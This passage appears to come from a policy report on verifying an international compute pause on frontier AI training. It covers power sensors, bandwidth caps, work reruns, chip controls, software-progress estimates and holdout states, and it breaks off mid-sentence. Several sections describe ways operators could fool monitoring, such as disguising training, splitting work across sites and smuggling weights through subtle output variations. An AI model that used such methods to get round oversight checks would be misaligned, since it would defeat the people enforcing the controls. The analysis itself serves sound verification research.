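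They also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. The program was right 92 percent of the time on average against types of disguise it had not seen before. It did worst, at 43 to 87 percent, against disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the program caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging for a pause because large training runs need thousands of chips, but the tests used no more than eight at a time.

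An operator that controls the software could report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-proof hardware that has not yet been built. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power while the model's weights were updated.

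Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Their program caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip itself raised that to at least 98 percent.

A working data center would be a harder test than the one Gargiulo and Kulp ran. They measured a single chip, and in their inference runs the models only read text, while a chatbot also writes it. The sensors would also need guarding, and their recordings could leak secrets, since other researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. An operator would want to keep the recordings on site and release only the verdict.

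### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could also avoid having to recognize large training runs by making them impractical. They would divide the chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with groups of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights.

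In ordinary training, each group processes its own share of the data. After every step, it sends out its proposed change to each weight, as a number of 2 bytes, and receives the average of all the groups' changes. In each direction, that comes to

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

A step took about 6.2 seconds, so the connection must carry about 131 GB per second each way. In inference, only text has to cross it. A group can read about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and each token takes 17 bits:

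40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. A cheating operator would use training methods designed for slow connections, so Scher and Thiergart assume that groups of chips could exchange changes to the model 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. That would cut the requirement to about 13 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which is enough for text but would slow even this kind of training about 100-fold.

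At 125 KB per second, just loading Llama into a group would take 75 days. Each group would therefore need a switch, in view of a camera, that opens a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would see cables and switches but no code. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could have such a system ready within two years.

The limit would hinder lawful work with images and video, which need more bandwidth than text. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect only modest near-term benefits, which would shrink as training over slow connections improves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists open practical questions, including how large the groups should be and how to replace broken chips securely.

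The right group size depends on the pause's limit. Without any outside connection, 128 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months and 10²⁵ FLOP in about three years. To enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need smaller groups or a second kind of check.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking training records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to reproduce the training run that produced those weights. If someone had secretly trained a larger model, inspectors would find snapshots that didn't match any declared run.

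Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version, in which the operator records all the work its chips do and inspectors rerun part of it. The operator also hands over a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the data, so that later changes can be detected. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different hash.

Inspectors need to check surprisingly few records. If a share p of the records is false and they pick n at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

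1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an example from Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of exposing an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, whether the site handles a million jobs or a billion.

A strict limit on training requires many more checks than a loose one. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.04 percent of that, so inspectors would need about 7,500 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, six checks would give them the same chance. These figures assume that all jobs are the same size and that rerunning a false record always exposes it.

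Rerunning honestly reported work also has to give the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya found that common inference software gives identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. A reader objected that keeping an entire data center reproducible would mean freezing its software or retesting it after every change. After Cankaya replied, the reader accepted the point for inference but still thought training would be much harder.

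To rerun a data center's work, inspectors need the model and its code, which no government would want a rival to have. They would therefore need a separate data center that both sides trust to keep both secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Controls built into chips

The most detailed information would come from the chips themselves. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) develops the idea of a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. Such a processor could enforce the licenses and connection limits of the proposed Compute Pause Button. According to Scher and Thiergart, it could also count the chip's operations and record the contents of the chip's memory.

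In an early version, the processor and the AI chip would sit together in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one form of this in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Building the same security into the AI chips would take perhaps three to five years.

In principle, the processor would reveal only whether the chip had obeyed the rules. Both governments would have to trust that it contained no backdoor for the other. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets approved code process data that neither side can see. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined government.

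### What inspectors could verify today

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine many of these methods into six layers, each of which should be able to reveal a violation if the others fail. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors such as power meters, together with reruns of declared work

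The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These need relatively little preparation, but how well they would work is unclear. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, though many of these solutions are still only proposals.

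The six-layer plan covers rules on runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP can be much smaller, so even all six layers might not enforce MIRI's limit.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements governments could verify with existing hardware and which would need new equipment.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
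|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause that lets inference continue belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues answer "no" for today, while MIRI claims that a treaty could start now. These positions are compatible because MIRI's plan would switch off whatever inspectors cannot verify. Governments that wanted a pause next month would have to either accept widespread shutdowns or let inspectors read the companies' code and records.

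Harack and colleagues expect data center rules to become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They think companies could design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years, because factories would have to make enough new chips to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. They chose pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, but their estimate of several months still looks optimistic. A year later, engineers were still working out how to design the equipment, although no government had made the serious effort they had in mind.

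### A design for chips already in use

Cankaya's 2026 proposal is meant for rivals who don't trust each other's hardware. It builds on Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which describes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The whole system would work like this:

1. The device calculates hashes of all data entering or leaving and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter in the fiber gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking.
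2. The operator stores the data behind the hashes.
3. Inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator then loads the matching data into a sealed room at the site, which contains three small computer clusters. The operator's side trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster reruns the work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

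Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

So far, researchers have tested parts of the system. Cankaya exactly reproduced the output of a small language model, and the engineering company Amodo Design is working on network taps. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude to build an AI inspector that judges from a chip's readings whether the chip is training or running a model. Cankaya and colleagues say the complete device still needs practical testing.

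One gap in the design is that an operator could hide data in tiny variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape a check that tolerates rounding differences. At a site where 200,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a model of one terabyte in under three days. Exact reruns could close most of this gap.

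A more serious problem for a pause is that the device monitors data leaving the building. This makes a secretly trained model hard to get out but doesn't directly stop anyone from training it there. To observe training, inspectors would have to tap the much faster connections between chips. Cankaya suggests checking inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

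### A site that declares only inference

Suppose an operator declares that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents does nothing but run one approved model for customers. Inspectors can compare several measurements with that claim:

| Measurement | Fits the claim | Suggests training | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of each chip | Rises and falls with customer demand | Thousands of chips follow the same cycle, with a dip at each update | A large batch of documents processed overnight |
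| Traffic between groups of chips | Mostly text, tens of KB per second | Many MB or GB per second, step after step | Loading a new version of the model |
| Reruns of sampled answers | The approved model gives the same answers | The answers come from different weights | A wrong software version in the records |
| Total work | Declared jobs account for nearly all the computing | Many chip-hours have no explanation | Broken or badly used servers |

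A single measurement would not show whether a site is keeping to the limit. At the error rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a site of this size that kept to the limit would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP completed in one day would need about 15,000 chips and should stand out. If the operator spread the same run over two weeks, it would need only about 1,000 chips, and the false alarms could hide it. Inspectors could look for chips that are flagged repeatedly and follow the same cycle, but an unusual lawful job might also be flagged repeatedly.

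Comparing the declared jobs with the site's total capacity has a similar weakness. The site can perform about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a banned run at MIRI's limit would use 15 percent of one day's capacity. If inspectors left 10 percent of a year's computing unexplained, the operator could hide 250 such runs. The same 10 percent would provide only a quarter of the compute needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A strict limit is therefore harder to enforce at declared sites as well as hidden ones.

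Hardware failures would also cause alarms, since some could leave an answer incomplete. At Meta's failure rate, a site of this size would have one about every half hour. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on steps for investigating anything unusual, with the operator disclosing more at each step. The draft leaves the details of an investigation open, partly because they are political. The reader who questioned the reruns also pointed out that a cheating operator could keep its violations within the normal error rate until inspectors got used to ignoring alarms.

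### Reinforcement learning

Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the chips update the weights to favor the better answers. The updated model then writes the next set.

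In reinforcement learning, the model's writing is ordinary inference and takes up much of the time. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that it took 49 to 58 percent of each cycle in new measurements and about 70 to over 90 percent in earlier ones. According to *SortedRL* (2026), the speed of writing depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory, as it does when chips serve customers. Power sensors might therefore classify most of a reinforcement learning run as inference. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's tests nor Gargiulo and Kulp's included reinforcement learning among their categories of training.

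The changing weights could still expose the operator. Once training had altered them, an exact rerun with the approved model would no longer match the site's answers. Limits on traffic between groups would also hinder the training, because the groups that write the answers need the new weights after every update. *SortedRL* reports that writing the answers typically takes 15 to 20 minutes per cycle for a model with 32 billion weights. But at 2 bytes each, those weights would take about six days to cross a connection of 125 KB per second.

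These checks fail if the operator splits the work between sites. One site could run an approved model that never changes to produce millions of worked solutions to programming problems, and another could train a new model on them. The first site would pass every inspection, and only text would leave it. Inspectors would see training only at the second site, which might use a small part of the total compute.

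A treaty would have to say whether the compute a model uses to write training data counts toward the limit. If it doesn't, a project that spends 90 percent of its operations on writing this data could use ten times the permitted compute. If it does, inspectors would have to trace what happens to a model's answers after they leave the site, and a lawful customer's order for a million answers might look the same as a violator's.

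### Host states with few inspectors or many secrets

A country with few specialists could rely on an international team that brought its own equipment. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognized undisguised training almost perfectly on types of chip absent from its training data, so a central laboratory could probably prepare one program for many countries. If an American company operates the site, its headquarters could also supply records. Local people would still have to guard the sensors and respond to alarms at night.

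Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because governments will use AI for intelligence and military work, and even a power sensor could reveal something about it. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing the rest. For militaries, they suggest research into data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors would check and fit with monitors before the owner moved them to a secret location. It would be difficult to confirm that nobody had tampered with a container after inspectors could no longer visit it.

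A government could demand that its military sites be exempt. As few as 40,000 H100-equivalents at an exempt site could reach even the loosest proposed limit in a year. Other governments would then have to accept that risk, insist that the site be switched off, or refuse to join the pause.

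## How long a limit on compute would keep working

A treaty can fix a limit in FLOP, but better software lets developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP each year. Developers also get more FLOP from each megawatt as chips improve, and they are learning to train one model across several distant sites. A limit that keeps dangerous models out of reach when a pause begins could therefore fail a few years later, even if inspectors never miss a violation. How soon depends mainly on how fast AI software improves, with estimates ranging from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

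### How fast better software cuts the compute needed

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. The gains come from better algorithms and training data. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

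Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much ability compute adds by itself. In their formula,

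ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the software. They found an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold fall, while the two older generations imply a four- or fivefold one.

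MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it and fits a line through those points. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold a year on a weighted average. Each line has few points, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold.

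At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used their own training experiments to estimate algorithmic progress at 2.1-fold a year in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got 2.5-fold. The main estimate of the four is for the compute needed to run models, not to train them. It comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the falling price of using open models and excludes the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware.

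Anson Ho, the benchmark study's lead author, reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year including post-training, which he offers as a personal judgment that might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | None given | Small experiments, extrapolated |
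| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | Four estimates, mainly of inference |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Test scores and training compute |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | One researcher's judgment |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Cheapest model at each level of ability |

The higher estimates may exaggerate the danger to a pause. They show how little compute a developer needs to match an ability that somebody else has already reached, and followers often learn from the leader's models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation doesn't let a small project get far beyond the model it copies, so the compute needed for a dangerous system that nobody has built yet may fall more slowly than tenfold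 a year. However, some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

### When a hidden site becomes large enough

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that outsiders can find reliably, performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a quarter of what it would need. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the site becomes large enough after

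t = ln 4 / ln g

years. For a threefold fall, that is 1.26 years, or 15 months. The table repeats the calculation for a slower rate, for Epoch AI's best guess and for smaller sites.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 22 months | 5.0 years | 10.5 years |
| 3-fold | 15 months | 3.4 years | 7.1 years |
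| 10-fold | 7 months | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |

These are the earliest dates on which someone could start a run that finishes within a year. If progress were fast, a cheat would do better to start later. With tenfold progress a year, a cheat who waited 12 months and then trained for five would finish about two months before one who started after seven months and trained for twelve. Inspectors would also have less than half as long to notice the later run. Epoch AI similarly expects developers to avoid runs longer than about nine months.

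Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters more than uncertainty about the starting point. If the dangerous system took 10²⁸ FLOP instead, every date would move back by about two years if progress is threefold a year and by one year if it is tenfold.

### Chips that do more per megawatt

Better chips let a smaller building perform the same number of FLOP, though they don't change how many a model needs. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives the same rate in 2026.

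This loosens any limit set in megawatts, including the limit on what satellites can find. The usual rule of thumb puts 10,000 H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site. Stargate Abilene has about 1.02 million on 824 MW of IT power, so 10 MW of the same hardware holds

10 × 1,020,000 / 824 ≈ 12,400.

If the number of chips of a given performance that 10 MW can power grew 40 percent a year, it would reach 34,000 in three years. After three and a half years it would reach 40,000, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, even if software did not improve. If better software also cut the compute needed for the same result threefold a year, a 10 MW site would be large enough after ten months.

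That assumes the hidden site can get new chips. If inspectors track every chip from the factory, a cheater can use only the chips it had hidden when the pause began, so it can't benefit from better ones. Chip tracking therefore protects a pause against hardware progress, which satellite monitoring cannot do.

Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a yearly improvement of about 1.3-fold in computation per dollar. Together with threefold yearly software progress, that cuts the cost of the chips needed for a given ability almost fourfold a year.

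Even H100-equivalents don't capture all of the improvement in chips, because they count only 8-bit operations. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A cap on H100-equivalents would therefore loosen over time for inference, and for reinforcement learning, which is largely inference.

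### Gains after the main training run

Developers have recently made some of their largest gains in post-training. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the gain on those tests was as large as the gain from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

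MIRI's draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can say with much confidence whether that is low enough, because post-training is the part of a model's compute that outsiders know least about, and Epoch AI found too little public data to calculate a trend in it.

A user can also get better answers without further training by letting a finished model work longer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments might therefore have to monitor inference as well as training. He adds that if dangerous results take a lot of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

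### Linking a company's own campuses

Large companies already train single models at more than one data center. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

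Splitting a run across a dozen sites makes little difference to the search for data centers. Each site would still use about as much power as Abilene, and dedicated fiber would connect them. Inspectors would have to count the work at all of a company's sites as one run, which they could do from a single owner's records. If the sites were in different countries, the host states would have to share those records.

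### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats training by many small participants over the internet, with no central point of control, as a separate development. Such training is much harder to do. A group of volunteers lacks all three things that, according to *Agora* (2026), ordinary large-scale training relies on: very fast connections, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator.

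Slow connections are the most obvious problem with training a model across scattered computers. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the updates for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days per step, so training for some 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years. Developers get around this by compressing what they send and by letting each participant complete many steps between exchanges, up to 500 in one set of tests.

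These methods work at a moderate scale. The developers of *Covenant-72B* (2026) compressed their updates more than 146-fold and trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Participants could join and leave freely. They describe it as the largest collaborative run of its kind. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text, it took

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

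That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but nearly half of what MIRI's draft would allow. Each participant used eight Nvidia B200s, which is slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch still doesn't expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade. It expects bandwidth to allow much larger runs, with chip supply as the main obstacle. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The whole Bitcoin network's equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt data center.

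During a pause, however, frontier training runs would stop growing. If the compute used in training runs over the internet kept growing twentyfold a year, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10²⁷ after two and a half years. That growth would probably not continue under a ban, because an open network has to recruit participants publicly and governments can deter them by publicizing penalties.

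A government that secretly linked its own small sites would be harder to stop. It could put 100 H100-equivalents in each of a hundred ordinary buildings, none of which would stand out from above. In tests that Epoch AI cites, dividing the work among eight groups of chips had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 chips spread across a hundred sites would do the work of about 4,000 at a single site. Ten months of software progress, at a threefold gain per year, would make up the difference. The government would still have to hide 10,000 chips from the inspectors who count them.

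Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that large models don't fit, and asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a training run. He concedes that a skilled adversary might disguise those patterns.

### Lowering the limit

Governments can respond to better software by lowering the limit, and MIRI's draft allows this after the treaty takes effect. The loosest ban that anyone has proposed in detail sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. To offset five years of progress, that limit would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if software improves 2.1-fold a year, 4 × 10²⁴ if it improves threefold, and 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring, if it improves tenfold.

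This reply works only if officials can tell how fast software is improving. The estimates above depend on a steady supply of new models, which a pause would cut off. Runs below the limit would provide some evidence, but officials would learn nothing from methods that a company or government kept secret.

It also assumes that inspectors can enforce the lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to work at declared sites but not at hidden ones. The permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. With threefold progress each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

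A low limit at least leaves time to adjust. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, developers would need almost six years to match Grok 4 within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than three years if it improves tenfold a year.

### Restricting research

MIRI would rather slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to two years of progress at the average rate, and another jump like that might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start, and then a limit on FLOP would offer little protection. Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months needs some restrictions on research, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

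Besides checking the methods used in permitted training runs, inspectors would interview researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a government recruited many of them for a secret program, others might notice. The plan assumes that researchers don't move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments open their classified programs to foreigners. Research is also much harder to detect than a data center, because a useful idea can fit in a notebook. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to calculate how much a research ban would slow progress.

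The plan also assumes that people do the research, but AI is doing a growing share of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the model made them four times as productive, though the paper considers that estimate probably too high. Globaia reports that in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI doubled the pace of software progress everywhere, the 15 months in the threefold example would shrink to less than eight.

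A pause that allowed unrestricted inference would let people keep using existing models to improve AI software. Tadepalli modeled AI systems doing this while the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. He cautions that this figure is not a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Still, the result suggests that a research ban would have to cover what people ask existing models to do, and inspectors could check that only by looking at the content of inference.

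### Whether progress needs large experiments

Software progress might slow during a pause even without a research ban. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most of the improvements made little difference, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. However, the Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with the size of the training run. When the researchers extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, two changes that help more in larger runs accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

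Researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas work. One of the people who trained GPT-4.5 has said that many improvements that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

The evidence for this reply is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger. They also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress and may depend less on scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that research might yield less if compute stopped growing, but lists ways around the problem, such as better predictions from small experiments and ideas that need no experiments.

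How much a pause slows progress would also depend on its limit. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would hardly slow research, because it would allow experiments larger than any publicly known training run, while a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop most large experiments. Even under the lower cap, developers would still have their existing knowledge, and a hidden site that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP would be large enough to benefit fully from the Transformer architecture.

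### What a few years could buy

A limit may need to work for only a few years. Governments could use the time to install better monitoring equipment, and researchers could work on alignment. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last for decades in case alignment proves harder.

If progress is threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would fail within five years against a hidden site of 10,000 chips, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep developers below Grok 4's level for slightly more than five years. If research restrictions and the lack of large experiments slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the lower limit would keep developers below that level for about 15 years.

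Governments would also need a safe way to end a short pause. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a company could train a model on its old chips as if it had 243 times as much compute. If governments lifted the limit all at once, the first new models could be far more capable than any that researchers had studied. Governments would have to raise the limit in steps and keep the inspectors in place while they did so.

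## Whether states would join and stay in

Governments can lower a compute limit, or lift it in steps, only while they remain parties to the agreement. No government has accepted such a limit so far. How many would need to join depends on where the chips are, who makes new ones and what countries outside the agreement could do.

### Which governments a pause needs

An agreement between the United States and China is the smallest that could hold back frontier AI for more than a few months. The two countries have 82 percent of the world's AI chips on their territory, by Epoch AI's count of deliveries. Government orders to American companies that operate chips in other countries could raise the share under the two countries' control to about 92 percent.

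| Members | AI chips on their territory | New chips they could control | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 82% | American designs and Huawei's output | The main factories and all other host states |
| The same two, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Probably a few points more | Nearly all | Chips that other countries already have |
| All six, with host states such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India and the larger European countries | Nearly all | Nearly all | Hidden sites and small holdouts |

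The 18 percent of compute outside a US-China agreement comes to about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 40,000 H100-equivalents running for a year, so the rest of the world has enough chips for about 180 such runs annually. Without the American-operated sites, it would still have enough for about 80. Scher and colleagues fear that a third country would catch up, and a lack of chips would not prevent that.

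Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter mainly because they make chips or the equipment and materials for producing them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI site operating in South Korea, yet two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are Korean. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and Japan supplies much of the equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories use. The United States can block most sales of new AI chips by refusing licenses for American designs, but Huawei allegedly obtained chips from TSMC despite American rules. Inspectors in the factories would make that much harder, and they would need the local government's permission to enter.

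Taiwan is the most awkward case. China claims the island and would not accept it as a signatory, so MIRI's plan has Taiwan accept inspections without signing. The inspectors would answer to a council on which China has a veto, so Taiwan's government might well refuse to open its most valuable factories to them without American guarantees.

An agreement that included host states would also cover chips outside the United States and China. The United States could control many of these through the American companies that operate them, so the most important host states to include are those whose own companies hold large numbers of chips. G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each have American approval to buy nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number needed for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

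### What a holdout could do

If the UAE refused to join and took over all the chips in the first 200 MW of its campus, it would have the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP every two months.

An embargo on new chips and spare parts would wear this stock down slowly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, nearly 150,000 H100-equivalents would be left after five years. If software kept improving threefold a year, those chips could do the work of about 36 million today, close to the world's current stock. A pause would probably slow software progress, but even at 1.5-fold a year, the holdout would gain more from better software than it lost in broken chips.

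It could also look for more chips. If it smuggled in a tenth as many as Epoch AI thinks had reached China by the end of 2025, it would have enough for another large training run. If China stayed out of the agreement or left it, Huawei could become a supplier.

A country that refused to pause may find skilled researchers harder to get than chips. In a 2025 interview cited by Scher and colleagues, David Luan, who then headed an Amazon AI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. A pause would leave many such people without their usual work, and a holdout could offer them jobs. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI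 companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, which is little compared with the other costs of a pause.

### What a pause would cost

At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure of nearly $200 million a month for a new 100 MW site, stopping all 15.7 GW on Epoch AI's list would forgo at most about

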